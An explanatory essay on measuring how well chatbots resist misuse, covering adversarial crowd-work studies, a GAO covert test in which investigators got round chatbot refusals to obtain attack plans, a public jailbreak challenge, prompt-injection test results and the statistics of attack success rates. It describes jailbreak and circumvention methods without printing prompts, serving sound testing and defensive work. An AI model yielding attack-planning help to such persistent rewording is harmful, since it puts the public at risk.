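Operators can learn how chatbots handle real users from conversation logs, covert tests of live products, open challenges with prizes, field deployments and incident databases. The baseline for judging this evidence comes from laboratory studies in which researchers paid people to misuse chatbots.

### Paid attackers, 2019 to 2021

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, paid crowd workers to attack a classifier trained on Wikipedia's discussion pages to detect offensive language. Workers had to write messages that the classifier would label safe but that they themselves considered offensive, meaning unacceptable in a friendly chat with someone they had just met online. They could earn up to five points a round, with two tries at each point. After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier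 on a thousand of these messages, then had workers attack both the new version and the old one.

The original classifier had an F1 score of 83% on ordinary test data, but workers trying to get offensive messages past it won an average of 4.56 out of 5 points. By the third round, they won only 1.6. Just 18.3% of their messages in that round got past both classifiers, but being allowed a second try brought their score to about a third of the available points. Their score rose to 2.89 when they wrote the next line of a conversation instead of a standalone message, because they could hint at something offensive without saying it.

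Workers who did not have to fool a classifier used profanity in 18.2% of their offensive messages, while those who did used it in 2.6% or less and relied more on negation and figures of speech. A classifier trained on the offensive messages written without this constraint had an F1 score of 13.7% on the third-round attacks. One trained on all three rounds reached 59.9%, which is still poor.

This experiment used conversations between pairs of people getting to know each other. No chatbot took part, and nobody answered the worker's message. People behave differently towards software. Xu and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hill and colleagues that found almost 30 times as much profanity when people talked to the chatbot Cleverbot as when they talked to another person.

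In 2020, Xu and colleagues had crowd workers attack chatbots, which produced the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. The worker spoke first, and each conversation ran to about 14 messages. Workers who marked a reply as unsafe also guessed what share of people would agree: almost nobody, under 10%, under half or more than half. An operator could use the same scale for flirtatious jokes, which only some forum members will find harmless.

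If the bots wrote half of the messages, about a quarter of their replies were offensive. These were old models that paid workers repeatedly provoked. In more than 42% of the conversations, the worker sent at least three unsafe messages or probing questions. Paid workers also continue until the task is over, but a forum user may leave after one dull reply or return a week later with a trick from another site.

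The researchers set aside 191 of the conversations as a fixed test. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* followed in 2021 with automated tests, including one for a fault that the paper names after Tay, in which a bot produces offensive text itself. The software sends prepared messages, some harmless and some hostile, and toxicity detectors score the replies. The test is easy to repeat and can give two bots the same input. But the prepared messages can't adapt to the bot's replies the way Tay's users did.

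### Five kinds of field evidence

| Source | Who attacks | Does it count failed attempts? | Who judges failure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Whoever used the service | Yes, if the detector finds them | A classifier or language model, with human spot checks | Attacks that look like normal messages, and usually who sent them |
| Covert tests of live products | Researchers or officials posing as users | The testers can, but they may not publish the count | The testers, sometimes with outside experts | How often real users try |
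| Open challenges | Volunteers, often competing for money | Yes | The organiser, by a rule set in advance | Bored and angry users |
| Field deployments | Real users of a bot that researchers run | Yes, if the researchers label them | Usually the research team | People who decline to take part |
| Incident databases | Anyone whose case becomes public | No | Journalists, then the database's editors | Failures that nobody reports |

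A source that leaves out failed attempts can show that attacks on a chatbot sometimes succeed, but not how often. This limitation was the main point of dispute over the most prominent covert test of 2026.

### Government investigators pose as users

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tried to get four chatbots to help plan attacks. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) dates the tests to May. GAO published *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 18 November.

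The investigators chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because usage statistics showed they were the four most popular platforms. After talking to experts, they chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, the companies did not know about the tests.

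All four platforms supplied information that GAO judged usable for an attack, each in less than 12 hours of testing. Safeguards reacted every time by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got around them with what GAO calls common techniques. GAO has not published the prompts or said which platform produced which plan.

GAO investigators checked the answers more thoroughly than most testers do, by consulting experts and visiting sites. A language model that scores jailbreaks may count a confident answer as a success even if it would never work. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, an Associated Press story, reports that the visits revealed misplaced roads in one case and high walls that would hide the targets in another. GAO still considered the plans largely viable, although it changed some checks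 for safety and did not test every instruction.

It is less clear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators combined the platforms' answers with outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details had come from. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. This supports the claim that the safeguards failed, but if experts judged the combined plans, they were partly judging the investigators' own work.

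Anthropic objected that GAO did not compare its results with what someone could find without a chatbot. GAO accepts that the information was not new but says the chatbots turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The tests don't support this claim about speed, because nobody attempted the same task with only a search engine. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that GAO considered measuring any gain in speed to be outside the scope of its work.

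The missing baseline is a serious problem for estimating how much chatbots help terrorists. It matters less for measuring robustness, because a chatbot that gives out forbidden information has broken its rules even if the same information is in a library.

GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results do not support comparisons between platforms. GAO tested each platform on only one of the two scenarios, so a slower result on one platform might mean only that its scenario was harder.

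### Three bad answers out of 325

One of the companies examined more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third had received benign answers, a third had been refused and a third had been redirected to something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO told the agency's interviewer that this almost showed off the safeguards, but that the investigators had still obtained what they wanted.

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and, FedScoop reports, found that three fell short of its policies. If those were the only failures, attacks succeeded in about 0.9% of responses by OpenAI's standard. GAO, using a different standard, counted the only test of ChatGPT as a successful attack.

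Both counts can be correct. OpenAI can use the first to see how its safeguards perform message by message, and the public can use the second to see what a persistent person can obtain in a day. But the first may miss a harmful plan built up from answers that each comply with the policy. A reviewer would have to read the whole conversation to notice it.

OpenAI also replayed the requests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The company reported that the new model refused more often, offered safer alternatives, and refused the prompts behind the three bad responses. Nobody outside the company has verified this, according to IBTimes UK. The replay has the same weakness as the fixed tests of 2020 and 2021, because investigators who met a refusal would try something else, as the crowd workers did in 2019. It would be more convincing to let the investigators test the new model for another 12 hours.

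SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company considers lower-risk than free or foreign ones and moderates differently. The result may therefore not hold for every kind of account, and a forum operator should test the bot from both new and old accounts. This doesn't excuse the failure, since an attacker can buy a subscription.

Covert testing also showed what happened after the chatbots answered. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. A test of the model alone would have revealed none of this. The removals also give testers a good reason to save each answer as soon as it appears.

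### Other covert tests

In November and December 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, working with CNN, opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help planning violence in 18 scenarios. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten were willing to help and that only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers.

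That design is better than GAO's for comparing products because it tested each one on many scenarios. Claude's good result does not contradict GAO's finding a few months later, because a chatbot can discourage a boy who asks for help and still give in to an investigator who spends hours looking for a way around its refusals. A platform needs both kinds of test to assess both risks.

Independent testers also need a definition of failure that doesn't depend on each company's policy. *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), from McGill University's Media Ecosystem Observatory, tested four consumer apps, including ChatGPT, rather than only the models behind them. It took its harm categories from a Canadian bill on social media safety. This lets testers compare companies by one standard, but it won't cover local rules such as a gardening forum's ban on flirting.

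An older test, from 2024, covered more products. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, tried jailbreaks on 17 consumer chat apps and found all of them vulnerable to some degree. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from alarming results. The apps have also changed since then, so the test is now useful mainly as history.

### Open challenges

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a chatbot protected by an early version of its filters against questions about weapons. The challenge had eight levels, and to pass each one, participants had to get the chatbot to answer a forbidden question. Anthropic reported that 339 people took part and held more than 300,000 chats over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them using a single jailbreak that worked on every level.

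These figures include the people who failed, so they are more informative than a list of successful jailbreaks. About 1.2% of participants completed the challenge, but that excludes anyone who broke the chatbot on seven levels and then gave up. The number of chats cannot be used as the number of attempts, because one attack may take several chats and some visitors may only have been looking around.

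Prize money changes who attacks a chatbot and how. A prize for completing all eight levels rewards patience and a method that works repeatedly, but a forum user who wants one embarrassing screenshot needs neither. Contestants also have no reason to swear at the bot for giving a bad answer. If few of them succeed, that is good evidence of how the bot handles skilled attacks on the chosen subject, but little evidence of how it treats an angry customer.

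The gardening forum could run a small contest of this kind, offering a plant voucher to the first member who gets a private copy of the bot to write something obscene. The operator would have to record every conversation and decide in advance what counts as a win, including whether a joking compliment does. Members might then try the same methods on the real bot, so the operator should fix the faults before announcing the winner.

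### Logs and live deployments

Logs record attacks by people acting for their own reasons, which no challenge or paid task can reproduce. Zeng and colleagues used such logs to count hostile messages that nobody had requested. But researchers studying past conversations cannot change the bot's replies to see what would have happened, which is why the apologies on Chatbot Arena remain hard to interpret.

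In a field deployment, researchers can change the chatbot's replies. Xu and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Paranjape and colleagues, who had built a chatbot for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which members of the public talk to bots made by university teams. The team compared several replies to offensive remarks and recorded whether people offended again. Avoiding the remark while using the person's name reduced repeat offences the most, ahead of asking people why they had said it, confronting them or empathising.

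Laboratory studies had produced different results. In Chin and Yi's experiment, people rated the bot as more enjoyable when it responded to abuse with empathy, and the onlookers in Cercas Curry and Rieser's study preferred polite refusals. These results don't necessarily conflict, because enjoying a reply, approving of it and stopping the abuse are different outcomes. For an operator who wants less abuse, the study that measured repeat offences is the most relevant, although its subjects were Alexa users in 2020. Xu and colleagues also warn that papers are difficult to compare because each team implements strategies such as avoidance differently.

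The Reddit experiment by Foote and colleagues is also a field deployment, and it shows the method's main drawback. The researchers have no conversations with the people who declined to take part.

A platform that runs its own chatbot can avoid this problem because its data already include everyone who uses the bot. However, the company may prefer not to publish the failures. The best arrangement would be for an outside team to have access to all the conversations, if the platform let it publish its count whatever the result.

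### Incident databases

Incident databases collect reports of past harm. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies heavily on press reports that people submit and editors review. It is useful for finding kinds of failure that testers have not thought of, such as Air Canada's chatbot inventing a discount policy.

Counting the entries is much less useful. Grok's many thousands of edited photographs could appear as a single incident, as could one customer's dispute with an airline. A rise in entries might mean that chatbots have become worse, that more people use them or that journalists have become more interested. A chatbot might have no entries because it has very few users.

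A chatbot's fame also affects which of its failures get reported. A rude reply from Grok can become national news, while the same reply from a gardening bot may never be mentioned outside its forum. Editors who rely on news stories also have to watch for fake screenshots. A forum's own incident log would partly avoid these problems if moderators recorded minor failures too.

### What testers owe the people involved

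In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a subreddit where people invite others to argue against their opinions, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted AI-written comments there for months. Users did not know that they were arguing with software or taking part in a study. Some comments included invented personal experiences, such as one written in the voice of a rape survivor. The subreddit's rules forbade undisclosed AI, and the researchers told the moderators about the study only afterwards. After protests, they decided not to publish the results.

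The researchers wanted to measure persuasion, and they argued that a realistic test required users who did not know they were talking to a bot. That argument is weaker for a test of robustness. A chatbot deployed on a forum should be labelled, so the operator needs to study users who know it is a bot. If the bot were hidden, the test would measure how users treat other people, which could be very different, judging by the Cleverbot figures.

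Asking users for consent can make a study less realistic. People who have just agreed to let researchers read their messages may behave better, and trolls may refuse. An operator could instead put a permanent notice beside the bot saying that researchers study the conversations, with a way to opt out. Regular members would probably stop noticing it after a while. A notice is weaker consent than a signed form, so it is better suited to studies that only observe the bot's normal behavior than to studies that deliberately provoke users.

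Covert testers have fewer people to deceive, but there may still be some. GAO's investigators misled four companies and their software. Abuse can also reach people. In 2016, human workers at Chorus read what their abuser wrote, and moderators at a modern company may read the conversations its filters flag. Testers who plan to send abuse should find out whether a person might read it and, if so, arrange the test with the company.

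Tests in public threads can harm bystanders. If a tester gets Grok to insult a named person, that person may see the insult, and deleting it won't remove copies. A private copy of the forum with invented members avoids this harm, but it also removes the audience that attracts some attackers. For tests of image editing, researchers can use pictures of people who have agreed to the specific edits. Consent never makes sexual images of minors acceptable, so testers should check only whether the chatbot refuses such requests, using a system that blocks any image before anyone sees it.

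GAO withheld its prompts so that other people couldn't copy them, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the findings (Scripps News, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*). Testers can share the prompts privately with the company and an independent reviewer. The reviewer is necessary because a company has an interest in the outcome when it checks its own failures.

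Restricting conversation logs to approved reviewers protects users whose own words could identify them, but few others can then check the labels. Leaving out user identifiers for privacy, as in the Arena logs, also limits what researchers can calculate. A random code for each user would solve this without revealing names, but it would also link everything that person wrote.

People have to read the test material to label it. The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data contain about 31,000 offensive messages, and three additional people checked the labels. If all three checked every message, they read offensive messages roughly 93,000 times, on top of the reading done in the original conversations. A language model can do the first pass and leave people only the doubtful cases and a random sample. This spares annotators a lot of abuse, but the sample still has to include messages the model labeled harmless,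 so that people can find the offensive ones it missed.

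## How should a robustness figure be calculated?

Two operators can honestly publish failure rates that differ a thousandfold for the same day's conversations, because they divide by different totals. Suppose a social network's public chatbot receives a million user messages a day. If 0.35% of them are jailbreak attempts, the share Zeng and colleagues estimated for Chatbot Arena, the bot faces 3,500 attempts a day. If 1% of those succeed, it breaks its rules 35 times a day.

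### One day, six rates

Suppose 250,000 people used the bot that day, and 1,000 of them made the 3,500 attempts in 1,400 conversations. They asked for 200 different forbidden things in total. The 35 failures occurred in 28 conversations with 25 users, who obtained 20 of the 200 things.

| What the operator counts | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 35 of 1,000,000 | 0.0035% |
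| All users | 25 of 250,000 | 0.01% |
| Attempts | 35 of 3,500 | 1% |
| Conversations with an attempt | 28 of 1,400 | 2% |
| Users who made an attempt | 25 of 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Different forbidden things | 20 of 200 | 10% |

All six rates are correct, but they measure different things. The rate per attempt describes how the bot handles an attack, and the rate per attacking user describes an attacker's chance of succeeding that day. The rate for all messages depends mostly on how many people attack. It would roughly halve if ordinary traffic doubled, even though the bot would be no more robust.

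In research papers, "attack success rate" usually means the share of goals that attackers achieve, where each goal is a different thing requested. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the term sounds like the share of attacks that succeed. Allowing more attempts at each goal can therefore raise the rate a paper reports.

### How repeated attempts add up

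If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a bot resists 99% of attacks (p = 1%), a user who tries 10 times has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after about 300.

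### Why real attempts don't follow the formula

The formula is valid only if every attempt has the same chance of success, but requests differ. If one of 100 forbidden requests always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts at each request, only 1% of the requests have succeeded, instead of the 63% that the formula gives.

Real results can look much like this. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a test of prompt injections against the model while it operated a computer, with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Without extra safeguards and with reasoning switched on, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, about nine scenarios should have had at least one success. Only one did, so all of the roughly 15 successes came from the same scenario. In a coding test with 40 scenarios, the formula predicts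 at least one success in about 27 scenarios, but only 13 had any.

For an older model, the gap grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but more than 99% for a hundred.

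Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single p with a range of probabilities, one for each request. They use a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and fit it to a modest number of attempts per request. If a share S of requests has succeeded within n attempts, they estimate the share within a larger number N as:

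1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from the fitted curve. When many requests almost never work, α is small and the success rate rises slowly with more attempts. Suppose 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3. The estimate for 1,000 attempts is then 70%, whereas assuming the same p for every request would give 99%. When Feng and colleagues used results from 100 attempts to predict those for 1,000, their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

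Their model still treats repeated attempts at one request as independent, but forum users learn from refusals. Someone whose plain request fails may switch to a role-play, and the tenth attempt may then have a better chance than the first, so the simple formula can give too low a figure. Users also copy one another, which links their attempts. If one person posts a trick that works, hundreds of others may succeed with it that evening, so an average of 35 failures a day could consist of many quiet days and a few with hundreds of failures.

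*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a robustness figure based on many attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ, either because the attacker varies the prompt or because the bot's replies vary. It recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means that nearly every reply was different. If a bot gives the same stock refusal 100 times, the tester has learned little more than from asking once.

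### What zero failures prove

If a bot never fails in 100 independent hostile conversations, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. With a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. When n is large, this chance is 5% at a failure rate of approximately 3/n, and smaller at any higher rate, so 3/n is used as a 95% upper limit.

Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects, how many patients they followed, and for how long. For a chatbot, this means asking who read the transcripts and whether the conversations were long enough for a persistent user to gradually overcome its safeguards.

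The result also depends on whether n counts attempts or scenarios. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in a browser with its strongest safeguards and found no successful injections in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Using all 1,290 attempts gives an upper limit of 0.23%. Using the 129 scenarios gives 2.3%, which is safer because attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Neither limit applies to kinds of attack that the test left out.

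Copied prompts would cause the same problem for our invented network. If it recorded no failures in a day of 3,500 attempts, the upper limit on its failure rate would appear to be 0.09%. But if prompts were copied as often as on Chatbot Arena, those attempts would include only about 1,200 distinct texts, and the limit would be 0.25%.

A low failure rate per attempt can also hide a high rate per request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from 2023, without any jailbreak. They counted no successes when the model answered each request once. When it answered each one 100 times, a language model acting as judge counted successes for half of the requests, although some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated. Zero successes in the first 50 attempts was consistent with a failure rate of up to 6% per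 attempt, and at 6% someone who can keep asking is likely to succeed.

### Adding the attacks a detector missed

The 3,500 attempts are themselves an estimate. Say the network's detector flags 4,250 messages a day and reviewers find that 82.4% of a random sample are real attempts. That gives about 3,500 real cases among the flagged messages. To these the operator has to add the real cases among the messages that the detector left alone:

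true cases = flagged messages × precision + unflagged messages × share of them that are real cases

Even a small miss rate matters when it applies to 995,750 unflagged messages. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of them and find two attempts, the miss rate is 0.2%, or about 2,000 missed attempts a day. Adding these to the attempts the detector caught gives a total of about 5,500, so the detector's recall is 64%. If the reviewers had found ten attempts, the estimate would be nearly 10,000 missed attempts, almost three times the number the detector caught.

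Even if a sample of 3,000 messages contains no missed attempts, the upper limit on their rate is 0.1%, which still allows about 1,000 missed attempts a day. An operator can learn more from the same reading time by sampling heavily from conversations where the bot refused something or the detector nearly fired, and lightly from the rest. The operator then has to weight each group's miss rate by the group's size.

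The 13.8% miss rate (four of 29 messages) from Zeng and colleagues should not be reused, for reasons given in their Appendix G. One of the researchers labelled the first 29 messages in a list of 300 instead of a random selection, and all 29 came from the first of the dataset's files. The published range of 5.5% to 30.6% assumes a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The 13.8% is a share of unflagged messages, but it is also easy to misread as the share of real cases that the detectors missed. That misreading would put their recall at 86%. If the sample were representative, their recall would be only about 6%.

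### When judges disagree about failures

Someone also has to decide which attempts succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues had three automatic judges score eight kinds of jailbreak. One attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the answers back. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, in 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and in 2.7% according to a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers reviewed 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 translated the request back into English without refusing or answering it.

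We can't fix this by choosing the strictest judge. For an attack that hides requests inside nested stories, the classifier gave a success rate of 0%, while the language model gave 37.3%. People would have to label the same answers independently to find out which was right.

Raw agreement between human reviewers can mislead, as it did for the two detectors on Chatbot Arena. If two people read the network's 3,500 replies to attackers and each marks 35 as failures, with only 20 in common, they agree on 99.1% of replies but on only 20 of the 50 that either marked. Cohen's kappa is then 0.57. The failure rate is 0.57% counting only replies both marked, and 1.43% counting those either marked. The reviewers should discuss the 30 disputed replies, and the operator should probably rewrite the rule that caused the disputes.

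If people label a sample of the judge's decisions, the operator can correct the judge's count. This requires the judge's recall and its *specificity*, the share of acceptable replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose the recall is 80% and the specificity 99%. The judge catches 28 of the 35 real failures but also flags about 35 of the 3,465 acceptable replies, so it reports 63 failures, or 1.79%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

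true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Here that is 0.0079 divided by 0.79, which is 1%, the right answer. But the result is very sensitive to the specificity. If the specificity were really 98.5%, the same 63 flags would imply a failure rate of about 0.4%. If it were 98%, the formula would give a negative rate, because the expected false alarms would outnumber the flags. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction for a different task, sets negative results to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is with a weak judge. Anyone who uses the formula should publish a confidence interval, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides one that allows for errors in the estimated recall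 and specificity.

When failures are rare, it is simpler for people to read all 63 flagged replies. This removes the false alarms and leaves only the missed failures to estimate.

A judge that misses most failures can make a bad bot look perfect. If a judge with a recall of 20% flags nothing in 100 conversations, the 3% upper limit applies only to failures it would detect, and the limit for all failures is about 15%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automatic judges for agents that handle transactions, likewise notes that no formula can recover the true defect rate when a judge reports no defects. It estimates that when a low-recall judge reports a defect rate of 10%, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%.

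Judges also need all the relevant text. Zeng and colleagues gave their judge only the first 600 characters of each message, so for 13% of the items the words that had triggered the detector were missing. Excluding those items raised the estimated rate of mistreatment only slightly, from 0.90% to 0.94%, but judging one reply at a time could produce a much larger error for sexual bargaining.

### Comparing two bots

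The fairest way to compare two bots is to assign users to them at random. The network would assign each account to one bot, because a user who switched bots between messages could carry a trick from one to the other. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 independent attempts per bot. Our network would collect that many in less than three days, though copied prompts would lengthen this because they aren't independent.

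Even after random assignment, the failure rate per attempt can mislead. Suppose two bots each fail 35 times a day against similar groups of users, but one refuses so many harmless questions that its users make 7,000 attempts to get past a refusal instead of 3,500. Its failure rate per attempt is 0.5%, compared with 1% for the other bot. The bot that refuses more looks twice as robust, although both failed equally often. Counting failures per 1,000 assigned users, including those who made no attempts, avoids this problem.

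When random assignment is impossible, an operator can compare conversations with similar opening messages, since users write these before the bot has said anything. In this invented example, bot A attracts more people who have copied a jailbreak:

| Opening message | Bot A: failed conversations | Bot B: failed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Copied jailbreak | 40 of 800 (5%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Plain forbidden request | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
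| Total | 42 of 1,000 (4.2%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |

Bot A does better with both kinds of opening but worse overall, because it faces harder attacks. If we give each kind of opening equal weight, bot A fails in 3% of conversations and bot B in 4%. Matching can't remove every difference between users, though. If two people open with the same words, one may give up after a refusal while the other continues for an hour.

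When two bots are compared, both have to face the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study's own attack counted as a success if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the rival had only one answer. In their own test, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated plain requests 50 times with very random output settings and got harmful answers to 83% of them. That is close to the 88% that the best jailbreak in another study had achieved on the same model, although the two studies used different judges.

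The ranking can even depend on the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini was less effective than another with a single attempt but more effective by the fifteenth. It is therefore best to publish results for several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100.

The operator should measure the judge's errors separately for each bot, because a comparison can be unfair even when both bots have the same judge. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The judge misses more failures by the first system and raises more false alarms about the second.

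### Copied prompts and silent updates

A rate that counts every attempt measures how often users currently succeed, while a rate that counts each distinct text once measures what share of different tricks work. Suppose one copied prompt accounts for 500 of the network's 3,500 attempts and 30 of its 35 failures. The overall failure rate is 1%, but the copied prompt works 6% of the time and everything else about 0.17%. Blocking that prompt would prevent most failures until somebody rewords it, which readers can't tell if the operator publishes only the overall rate.

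Copies also make the result look more certain than it is. If the 35 failures were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.7% to 1.4%. But 30 of them came from one prompt, so the rate could be very different on a day when nobody shares that prompt. A *cluster bootstrap* gives a better interval. A program repeatedly draws whole groups of related attempts at random, recalculates the rate each time and reports the range of results. The attempts could be grouped by similar wording or by user.

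A bot can also change during the measurement. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and operators edit system prompts and filters. Suppose our bot fails in 1% of attempts for 20 days, then an update raises the rate to 3% for the next ten. With the same number of attempts each day, the monthly average is 1.7%, which is not the rate of either version. The operator can look for such changes by sending the same small set of test prompts every day and comparing the replies. If the replies change suddenly, the operator should calculate separate rates for the days before and after the change.

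A model's name alone doesn't identify what the tester measured, because settings can matter as much as the version. In Anthropic's coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 7.03% of attempts with reasoning on and 17.44% with it off. For Opus 5 with reasoning on, an extra safeguard cut the failure rate from 0.56% to 0.18%.

### What a published figure should state

Developers don't yet report robustness in a common form. VentureBeat compared what four companies had published about prompt injection by mid-2026. Anthropic gave results for four kinds of product and for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of product, Meta used a set of 97 tasks, and Google had published no such test for its Gemini 3 models. Readers can't rank the companies from these documents.

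The failure rate should also appear next to the rate of over-refusal. Anthropic reports that in tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often.

Severity needs separate counts. If 30 of the network's 35 failures were flirtatious jokes, four were sexual stories and one was a sexual story about a real person, an average score would bury the one that matters most. A published figure should therefore state:

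- the rules the bot had to follow, including how reviewers scored borderline replies
- who the attackers were, how they came to use the bot and how many attempts each could make
- the unit, with the number of failures and the total behind every percentage
- the dates, and any change to the bot between them
- the model version, settings, system prompt and filters
- who or what judged the replies, with the judge's error rates and the agreement between reviewers
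- the share of permitted requests that the bot refused
- the number of failures at each level of severity
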